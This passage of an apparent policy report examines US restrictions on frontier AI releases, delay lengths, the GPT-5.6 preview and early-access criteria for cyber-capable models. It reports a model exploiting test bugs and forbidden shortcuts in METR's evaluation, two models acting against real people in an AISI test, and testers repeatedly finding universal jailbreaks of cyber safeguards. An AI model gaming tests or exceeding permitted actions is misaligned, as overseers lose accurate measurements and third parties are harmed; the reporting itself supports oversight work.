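The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had done this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder says Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 exploit-writing tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

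A model trained on answers from an American system with cyber safeguards might well show this pattern, since it would have seen few working exploits. But a model whose developer had put little effort into teaching it to hack would show it too. Copying also can't explain all of China's progress. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that Chinese laboratories improve partly by publishing their models, which leads to wide use, further improvements and then more use.

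A rival can't copy a model until it can send requests to that model, so a three-month delay postpones copying by up to three months. In the meantime, the rival can copy the previous model. Limiting access to known partners offers more protection because a few dozen organisations are easier to monitor than millions of accounts. However, partners may get answers produced without cyber safeguards, and those answers would be especially valuable to a rival trying to copy the model.

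Developers can also sell a model widely while trying to block copying. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 without notifying the user. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says this angered AI researchers, who thought it misled users and hampered open research. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible two days after the launch. Hidden downgrades are particularly bad for research because someone comparing models could unknowingly record the weaker model's answers as Fable's.

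In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from the crackdown. Still, closing fraudulent accounts addresses copying without taking a model away from ordinary customers, so it makes sense to try that before delaying a release to prevent copying.

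### What allies did when they lost access

The June directive barred foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European Commission said on 14 June that it was assessing the practical effects. New Space Economy (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson asked for measures that did not discriminate against partners and said the decision showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. President Emmanuel Macron told a G7 meeting that the order was a "wake-up call" about AI's dangers but that the limits were a "bad thing", according to the Grenada Chronicle.

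French politicians called for faster support for the French developer Mistral AI and for public contracts that favour European suppliers. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the shutdown as another step towards making it normal for countries to cut off foreign services.

Allies also asked to regain access. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* cites reports that the Trump administration would not grant British requests. EU and American officials discussed a trusted partner scheme, but Washington made no commitment at that stage.

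There is much less evidence that the shutdown led governments to fund their own models. The EU presented a package on cloud computing, AI, chips and open-source software on 3 June, nine days before the directive, so it can't have been a response. A Fortune article reposted by MEXC mentions a proposal for countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK to pool their computing power. TechRepublic points out that recent deals and public spending still leave the UK and Europe heavily reliant on American companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* credits the restrictions with getting allies to discuss a future without guaranteed access, a more modest effect than the June speeches suggested.

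A country without its own frontier model could make itself less vulnerable to losing access by keeping an open-weight model running on domestic computers, though that model would be some months behind the frontier. It would cover most office work and customer service during a shutdown, but a hospital or bank searching its software for flaws would be worse off without the stronger model.

For the United States, the lasting harm may be lost trust, and an export limit of only a few weeks can affect sales for years. If a European buyer thinks there is a 10% chance each year that Washington will cut off its supplier, the chance of at least one cut-off over a five-year contract is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The buyer might then choose a slightly worse model that it can host itself, even if American access is working without problems when it signs.

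### Who gains power from restriction

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting models gives a few companies and US agencies too much control over who can use the best AI and which questions it will answer. It notes that the White House became tougher on AI after a public dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, so outsiders may reasonably suspect that officials use safety rules to discipline a company. It also predicts that countries worried about losing access to American models will turn to Chinese ones.

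Stimson thinks restriction works only briefly, because open models would match Mythos within about a year, and that governments should focus on patching and resilience instead. Open models may have caught up sooner, at least at building complete exploits. The House committees report that in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an American developer judged an open model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) comparable to Mythos Preview at that task.

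People who favour restriction can accept that it is temporary, since anyone arguing for a head start already assumes this. Stimson concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. It criticises the administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the cybersecurity agency CISA while restricting models. But holding back a model costs the government little, so the restrictions probably didn't cause the proposed cut.

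Supporters can also point to the risks of models that nobody controls. The AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. The House committees cite a series of breaches at large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool with a DeepSeek model. This example supports both sides, because it shows that open models can be used to harm people and that limits on American models don't protect the victims.

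The argument about concentrated power is harder to answer. Leaving the choice to developers still concentrates power, since Anthropic alone chose the Glasswing partners. Publishing the weights would remove that concentration but permanently give up control of the model. A government that restricts access therefore needs a way to show that it isn't rewarding friends or punishing critics, and so far the American rules make that difficult.

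In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories while everyone else has to work without knowing the rules. A company that has read the rules can prepare a secure environment, schedule the tests and tell investors when to expect a release, while a company that hasn't may have to delay a launch while it finds out what officials want.

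Even public rules cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. If a review costs $5 million in staff and security, that is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company with $50 billion, but 10% for one with $50 million. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that companies will compete for political favours when they should be competing for customers. Large companies can usually afford more lobbyists.

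A small company with a closed model has to follow the framework but may not have seen it. Defenders of the framework can reply that the reported exemption for open models spares many small developers, though it doesn't help this company. They can also fairly argue that the tests themselves need to stay secret, but that doesn't require secrecy about deadlines, security requirements or the definition of a covered model.

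### What the public loses when tools arrive late

Most of the evidence from June is testimony. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote that the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders". They had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but they also knew what their teams had been using them for. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the shutdown cut short experiments with defensive uses and that a ban on foreign nationals could split security teams that include non-US staff.

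CAISI's tests give a rough idea of how much performance users would lose on different kinds of work. Using Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview would lower the score from 80.1% to 60.7% on rewriting programs in another language, but only from 92.9% to 90.9% on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 is a different version with tighter safeguards, so these figures don't measure exactly what its customers lost.

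Some users have a good substitute. Fortune (2026) reports that Harvey, a legal technology company, built a model on Kimi K3 and said it outperformed Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. Harvey's customers would lose little if access to Fable were delayed, however well Fable scores on general tests.

The loss from a delay is therefore the extra value each user would get from the new model over the next best tool, multiplied by the number of users and the length of the delay. If the new model would save a million people one more hour a month than the next best tool, they would lose three million hours in a three-month delay. That estimate would leave out losses that continue after the delay ends, such as a break-in through a flaw that a defender would have found in time with the new model. Nobody has published an estimate of this kind for the June shutdown, and test scores alone aren't enough to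 make one.

### Why revenue and security need separate lines

A simple way to weigh a delay is to convert its effects into dollars and subtract the costs from the benefits. For example, a delay might cost a developer $400 million in sales and lower the chance of a $30 billion cyberattack from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million, so on this measure alone the delay appears to lose $100 million.

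But some of the lost revenue goes to other companies. If $300 million of it goes to other American developers, the country loses only $100 million in sales, and the delay appears to produce a net gain of $200 million. Even the $100 million overstates the loss, since sales aren't profit. But if the delay lowers the chance of an attack by only a fifth of a percentage point, its expected benefit falls to $60 million, less than the lost sales. The security estimate is far less certain than the sales estimate, which a single total doesn't show.

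The losses also fall on different people. A developer's shareholders bear the lost revenue, and they can recover some of it when the model goes on sale. A patient whose hospital loses its computers had no share in the profit and gets nothing back from later sales. Adding the two losses together assumes that a dollar of one can make up for a dollar of the other, which is a political judgment.

A government that adds up the costs and benefits of restricting access to a model can count "American leadership" twice, as revenue for AI companies and as a security benefit, even though much of the security benefit depends on that revenue paying for the next model. It can still put a price on security, as it does when it decides how much to spend on flood defences. But it should report the developer's losses, the users' losses and the security effects separately, and if it combines them, state the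 relative weight it gave each.

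## Setting the length of a delay

Each day of a delay has drawbacks for users and the developer, so the right length depends on what people will do with the time. They can test the model, strengthen its safeguards, patch the software that attackers could use it against, or warn the organisations most at risk.

### What a delay can buy

These jobs take different amounts of time, and a different result shows that each is finished:

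| Purpose | Rough length | Sign that the job is done |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Weeks | Testers have finished the planned tests on the version due for release, and extra time no longer raises its scores much |
| Strengthen safeguards | Weeks, with a retest after each change | Outside testers can't find a universal jailbreak within an agreed number of hours |
| Patch software | Months | Users have installed fixes for an agreed share of the serious flaws |
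| Warn those at risk | Days | The organisations have confirmed that they got the warning and know what to do |

A government that confuses the time needed to warn people about a weakness with the time needed to repair it will set the wrong length for a delay. Officials can brief a few dozen banks about weak cryptography in a week, for example, but the banks may need years to replace it, so a one-week delay would do almost nothing to help them finish that work.

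The tasks can overlap, which shortens the delay needed. If testing takes 3 weeks, safeguards 5, patching 12 and warnings 1, the delay needs to last 12 weeks when all four start together, or 21 when each starts only when the previous one ends.

Who already has the model also matters. Only the developer, the government and some outside testers need it for testing and safeguard work. Patching requires partners to search their own software with the model, so withholding it from them adds almost no patching and can even reduce it. Suppose a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model five months after the restricted one is ready. A one-month review before partners get access leaves them four months to find and fix flaws instead of five.

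### The GPT-5.6 preview

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how hard it can be to tell what a delay achieved. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been previewing the model to the US government for about a month before the planned launch. The company expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer. On 26 June it gave access to about 20 approved companies.

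TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the request followed concerns at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. The model's test scores make the concern understandable. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.5%. Mythos Preview scored 74.2%, and GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, scored 47.9%.

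OpenAI agreed but objected to the process. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. The Information reports that chief executive Sam Altman gave staff the same reason. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

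The company planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with ordinary work. About 20 companies used the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. From them, OpenAI could learn something about the effect on ordinary work, but little about how the safeguards would affect the much larger public that uses ChatGPT.

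On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's release, and Axios reported it the next day. CAISI had run further tests, and OpenAI had kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. If so, OpenAI could have ended the preview at any time, but it had good reason to wait because it had just seen the government force Anthropic's newest models off the market.

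GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI published a system card, its report on a model's tests and safeguards, on each date. Comparing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the best public evidence of what changed in between.

The most important addition in July describes how AISI attacked the safeguards. In every round of testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't, so a criminal would probably need longer. Some of these rounds may have taken place before 26 June, in which case the preview only affected when the public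 heard about them.

Other figures show little improvement over the 13 days. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 81.6% of the high-risk cyber cases according to the June card and 80.6% according to the July card. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Because that comparison is with older models, the company may have tightened the safeguards before the preview. The tighter safeguards also meant that a limit remained after the delay ended. OpenAI acknowledged that they could interfere with harmless work and let users retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

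The public learned least about what the government found. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on CAISI's cyber tests, but the cyber part of the GPT-5.6 card does not. Officials may have learned a great deal in private, but without published results, outsiders can't judge whether 13 days was too long or too short.

At least one problem became known only after the release. The AISI test in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations began on 25 July, and AISI told OpenAI about Sol's part in it on 3 August. Even a 30-day preview would have ended on 26 July, eight days before OpenAI heard about the problem.

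### How far 30 days goes

The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before partners get it. That is probably enough for a first measurement of what the model can do, but it leaves little time for testing safeguards. Four private firms spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards, starting on 3 June. They already knew OpenAI's systems from earlier launches and could see the monitor's reasoning, so a new team with ordinary access would have needed longer.

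Retesting takes up much of the delay. If testers need a week to find jailbreaks and the developer needs a week to fix them, 30 days allows only two full rounds. After the second round, a government would know that the developer had fixed the known jailbreaks, but not how hard it would be to find another.

More computing power can shorten part of this work. OpenAI spent over 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, enough to run 10,000 chips for about three days. The best attack the search found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI's fixes cut that rate to zero. But AISI's testers still found other jailbreaks, so an automated search can't replace people who try something new.

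A short review also tends to underestimate a model's abilities. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.9% of the time with two hours per task and 33.7% with six. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, the model searched real software for several days at a time. Testers with a fixed deadline will be tempted to drop the long tests, which most closely resemble how a patient attacker works.

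Extra days of testing don't help if the test is faulty. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. METR did not consider the measurement robust. Redesigning the test might have solved this, but repeating it for another month would not have.

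For hosted models, some of this work can continue after release. For an open-weight model, the developer must finish any test that could lead it to keep the weights private before publishing them. A government would therefore have reason to ask for a longer delay if a developer planned to publish the weights of a very capable model.

### What the 90-day custom can and cannot teach

By convention, a security researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes it after a set period, usually 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Researchers adopted the deadline because makers used to leave reported flaws open for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known standard. If the maker releases a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users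 can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker normally gets only seven days to fix it.

The 30-day review and the 90-day custom have different purposes. Most patching starts when partners get the model, which can be after the review has ended. If a partner found and reported a flaw on the first day after a 30-day review, the maker would have until day 120 to fix it. The GPT-5.6 preview was much shorter than 90 days. For a flaw that a partner reported on 26 June, the 90 days ended on 24 September, 11 weeks after the public got the model.

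Delaying general availability until 90 days after partners get access would not fit the problem very well, though a government could do it. Each flaw has its own 90-day period, and partners keep finding new flaws, so there is no date on which all the periods end. Releasing a model without safeguards also helps attackers more widely than publishing a flaw in one program, because they can use the model to search every program. Maintainers may still finish few patches during the delay. At the pace that open-source maintainers managed in the autumn, they would complete about 330 patches in 90 days, less than a tenth of their backlog.

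The more useful lesson from the 90-day custom is that everybody knows the deadline beforehand and only a few stated reasons can change it, so a maker that has done nothing by day 89 can't count on another three months.

### After an equal model is freely available

How long a delay stays useful depends on when attackers can download an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On tests of single skills, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, while on simulated networks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier.

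If the same gap had followed the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, an equally capable open model would have appeared between early August and early November. This range fits the congressional report that an open model was comparable at building exploits by September. However, AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump of spring 2026. A government should therefore treat the range as a forecast and test new open models as they appear.

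A delay can still be worthwhile after a rival open model appears if that model is weaker in some ways and defenders are still patching. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 serious flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit, and users install fixes for 50 of them each week. If no rival exists yet, four more weeks of delay let users fix 200 flaws before attackers get such a model. Now suppose attackers can download a model that exploits 60% of the flaws. Users still fix 200 flaws in the next four weeks, but the delay helps with only 80 of them, the 40% that the open model can't exploit. If the open model could exploit all of them, the delay would protect none and would still keep the better tool from defenders who lack access.

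If nobody is patching, a longer delay only postpones the harm, because the same flaws will still be open to attackers whenever the model is released. When users are patching, a delay still helps even if they would have installed the same fixes just as quickly without it, because the fixes are in place before attackers can use the model.

A somewhat weaker open model may end the useful part of a delay sooner than its average score suggests if it is cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long attack on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker using GLM-5.2 could try nearly twice as often for the same money.

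### Fixed, conditional and lapsing delays

A government can set a date, set a condition, or set a short period that ends unless officials renew it with reasons.

With a **fixed period**, the developer can plan a launch and customers know how long they will wait. Nobody has to argue about whether the work is finished. But testers may rush or skip the slow tests to meet the date, and maintainers may have patched nothing by then. A fixed period can also be too long. If a four-week review has found nothing after two weeks, customers wait two more weeks for no benefit.

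A **condition** ties the delay to its purpose. For example, the delay could last until patches for the 50 most serious flaws in hospital software are installed. But a condition may be impossible to meet. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, and OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model, so a condition that none exist would keep every model off the market. People can also meet a badly chosen condition without achieving its purpose. If the target is 500 patches of any kind, maintainers can reach it by fixing the 500 easiest flaws.

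Small differences in how a release condition is worded can reverse the decision. The evidence of 9 July would have supported releasing GPT-5.6 if the condition had been that OpenAI address every jailbreak that testers reported, but waiting if it had been that AISI fail to find a new one in a day of trying. OpenAI said in June that the government supported a wide release soon, barring any concerns in the remaining tests. It didn't say what would count as a concern, so only the people involved could know what condition the delay depended on.

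A **lapsing delay** makes release the default because the delay ends unless officials renew it. They might get 30 days and could renew only by explaining what work is unfinished, what progress people have made since the last decision, and how long the rest should take. This makes it harder to extend a delay just because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. It works badly if officials copy the same reasons into every renewal. The delay can also end by accident if an overworked agency misses the deadline while a serious flaw remains unfixed.

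Combining the three avoids most of these failures. Officials could start with a fixed period for testing, allow renewals only for a named condition, and set a final date based on when they expect attackers to have an equally capable model. For GPT-5.6, officials could have issued a notice on 26 June setting a 14-day period, and asked AISI to retest the safeguards before it ended. On 10 July they would have had to decide whether new jailbreaks justified another 14 days. They might well have allowed the release anyway because AISI expected to keep finding jailbreaks, but they would have had to give that reason.

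## Choosing who gets access early and on what conditions

In late April 2026, Anthropic wanted to expand access to Claude Mythos Preview from roughly 50 organisations to about 120. The White House objected, although it had no formal power at the time over who got access. A government that takes part in such choices needs a way to decide which organisations should get access first and what conditions they must accept.

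### The dispute of April 2026

White House officials thought more users would mean more risk of misuse, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model, which the NSA was already using.

The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that the company replied that compute "is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government.

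Neither side published figures, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Even if capacity was short, the government could have asked Anthropic to reserve a share for public agencies and let the new partners divide the rest. Officials also had a conflict of interest in objecting, because the NSA would get faster service if fewer other organisations had the model.

A leak made the security objection more persuasive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and demonstrated it live to Bloomberg. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group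 still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The number of people with access does matter, and a government that counts only organisations will overlook it. For example, 50 partners with 100 users each have 5,000 accounts to protect, while 120 partners with 20 users each have 2,400. But this leak reportedly came through an Anthropic contractor, so keeping the list at 50 partners would not have prevented it. Security conditions need to cover the developer's contractors as well as its partners.

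On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had previously opposed admitting. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand. Neither has explained why the government changed its mind.

### Five tests for admitting a user

In June, the criterion Anthropic described most clearly was **how many people depend on the applicant's systems**. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many of these partners were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations rely on.

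Few hospitals or water companies would reach 100 million people on their own, but a company that makes their software might come close. If its pump controllers run in 3,000 water utilities that serve 20,000 people each, 60 million people depend on it. A count of people also ignores how badly an attack would hurt them. Losing a video service for a day matters less than losing clean water, even if the video service has many more customers.

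**An applicant's ability to patch the flaws it finds** determines how much early access protects people. A government could ask how long the applicant took to fix its last 20 serious flaws and how many are still unfixed. Suppose one applicant's software serves 100 million people, but it fixes only 10% of serious flaws within three months. Another serves 20 million people and fixes 80%. Multiplying users by the share of flaws fixed gives 10 million for the first and 16 million for the second, so the smaller applicant would probably make better use of the model. The first might still deserve a place if someone pays for more engineers.

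**The applicant's security** matters because intruders could use the applicant's account or steal its list of unfixed flaws. Anthropic required each new Glasswing partner to meet its security requirements before getting access. A reviewer should also ask what the model will be able to reach inside the applicant's network. An organisation that runs the model on an isolated copy of its code exposes much less to an intruder than one that connects the model to live systems.

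**Whether the applicant needs this model** is often the easiest test to overlook, because almost everyone would like the best one. OpenAI's results suggest that the most permissive model isn't always the best choice for defenders. In its Daybreak programme, the Blue tier gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer cyber safeguards, and the Red tier adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

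OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to members of the lower Blue tier, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only to Red members. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. A team that mainly searches its own code for flaws might therefore lose nothing by staying in the Blue tier.

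**Legal accountability** gives an applicant a reason to follow the rules and lets others sue if it doesn't. OpenAI's contract for its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot requires customer organisations to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of their access, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large bank can accept such a term, but a volunteer who maintains a free program might risk their savings by signing it. The promise is worth little if the customer has no assets or if courts in its country won't enforce it.

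Security and accountability work best as minimum requirements. A very high score on dependence shouldn't make up for badly protected accounts, because attackers would be especially interested in that applicant's flaws. A government can use the other three tests to rank the applicants who meet both requirements.

These tests suit cybersecurity work, but other fields would need some different ones. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Most of a biology laboratory's work doesn't involve software patches, so a reviewer would have to ask about its controls on dangerous materials instead.

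### Conditions that can come with access

OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its extra checks to prevent all misuse. Each condition deals with a different part of the problem.

**Identity checks** establish who is requesting access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes two controls OpenAI uses for individuals. OpenAI first checks a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the person's device, through a company called Persona. The person must then log in with a physical security key. An attacker who tricks someone into revealing a password still can't copy the secret stored on the key. OpenAI originally gave individual members until 1 September to adopt these keys, then extended the deadline to 1 October for existing members.

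An ID check shows who someone is but little about what they intend, and it can turn away honest people. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user complained of being refused access, and support replied that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals.

**Logging** records which account used the model, when, and for what. Someone also has to check the log, as the Mythos leak shows. If Anthropic had compared the active accounts with a list of approved people every day, it might have caught the intruders well before a journalist did, though the contractor's involvement could have made the activity look legitimate.

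**Data retention** rules set how long the developer keeps records of users' requests. Anthropic kept Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). That helps with misuse discovered quickly, but if a victim notices a break-in after three months, the developer will already have deleted the requests that led to it.

Many business customers want the developer to keep none of their data. In April, OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit this option for its more permissive models, especially for customers who reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI sees less of what they do. Customers have a good reason to ask for it, because a log of a hospital's security work, for example, would contain its unfixed flaws, and attackers would want to steal it.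 A reasonable compromise is to delete the content of requests fairly soon and keep a record of accounts, times and types of request for a year or more.

**Limits on use** define what a member may do with the model. Under OpenAI's current rules, Daybreak members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into products for customers. Access is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular staff and projects. Requests for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, must also come from an approved internet address.

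Such rules apply to the user, but the model may still break them. In AISI's July test, for example, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI advises Daybreak members to run security work in controlled environments without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems. It also strongly encourages them to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them. A government could make both precautions compulsory for the most permissive models, with exceptions for work that needs a live connection.

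**Incident reporting** lets the developer know when something has gone wrong. Under the pilot contract, a customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone has used its access without permission. The contract has no provision for notifying a government or other members. If the same criminals are attacking ten partners, each partner may report one odd login without learning about the other nine. A clearinghouse that receives every report could warn all ten.

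**Removal** lets the developer cut off one member without switching off the model for everyone. The pilot contract allows OpenAI to suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. OpenAI can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but a hospital that relies on the model for its security work could lose it over a misunderstanding. A short suspension while someone investigates, followed by a decision with reasons, would protect the hospital better at little extra risk.

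### When the developer chooses

A developer knows what its model can do and can usually check applicants faster than a government. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself and had them at work on the day of the announcement. But developers also want to please their best customers. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the groups Anthropic and OpenAI chose often included major business customers.

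Anthropic hasn't published the full list of its partners, citing security concerns, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing to Power Grids, Hospitals, and Water Systems*. Attackers would be able to use the list to choose whose accounts to target. But without it, nobody outside the company can check whether Anthropic favoured its customers. Anthropic could publish the number of partners by industry, country and size without naming them.

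OpenAI wanted to use clear, objective criteria and leave less to judgement. It began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automatic identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. In April it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and hoped to automate more of the process over time.

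The programme still involves plenty of judgement. OpenAI now considers the applicant's intended use, the risks, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Applicants can't easily tell whether they meet the last criterion. Those approved for Daybreak Red still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. As the models have become more capable, OpenAI has added access levels where it again decides case by case.

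### When the government chooses

In July, sources told CNBC that the Trump administration would decide which organisations could use new frontier models early. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which one of the sources said would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models.

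That would go well beyond the coordinating role the executive order gave the clearinghouse. A White House official told CNBC that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models, and an official had told Axios something similar about GPT-5.6. But the government's 28 messages to AI companies about cleared partners show that officials were approving names, even if companies were formally free to ignore them.

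A government has information that a developer lacks. It may know from intelligence work that an applicant is a front for a foreign state, or that a little-known company supplies half the country's power stations. It can also consider what several developers are doing, so that ten hospitals don't get four models each while the other hospitals get none. But officials can use control over access to reward supporters, and they have their own uses for the models, as the argument over Anthropic's computing capacity showed.

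According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, membership of the trusted-partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but people outside the administration are confused about it. Before officials finished the framework in August, Axios reported that it should specify which trusted partners would get early access. The final version stayed secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment on whether foreign governments could qualify, and that the UK didn't respond.

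If the criteria for early access aren't published, a company that wants access may spend money on security improvements that officials don't consider when choosing partners. Officials can publish the criteria with very little risk to security while withholding the partners' names, which may protect the partners from attackers.

### When published rules decide

Under published eligibility rules, anyone who meets the requirements gets access. No government runs such a system for frontier models yet, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's application schemes only partly work this way.

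The main advantage of clear rules is that they let software handle the simple applications and leave the difficult ones to people. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If a reviewer needs two hours for each application, 200,000 applications would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working for a year.

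Published rules also help attackers who want to look like legitimate applicants. A criminal group could register a company, set up a website and wait until the company is old enough to qualify. The organisation running the scheme can make this harder by keeping its fraud checks secret even though it publishes the requirements, just as a bank publishes who can open an account without explaining how it spots forged documents.

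For models in the middle tiers, the best of the three methods is probably for the developer to apply published rules, because there are many applicants and a mistake does limited damage. Applicants for the most permissive models need closer review because a single bad choice could do much more harm. Government officials could check these applicants for links to hostile states and, if they object, give a reason within a fixed time. The developer would otherwise apply the same published rules to all applicants, including its own customers.

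### Applicants who fit the tests badly

**Small utilities and hospitals** often serve too few people to qualify and have no staff to fix the flaws a model finds. Anthropic's June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations, but a programme of a few hundred members can't include every rural clinic. Many of these small organisations would benefit more if someone else used the model for them. OpenAI offers this through managed services, in which a security company's trained staff use the model and give the customer the results. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the companies that will use Daybreak to protect their customers.

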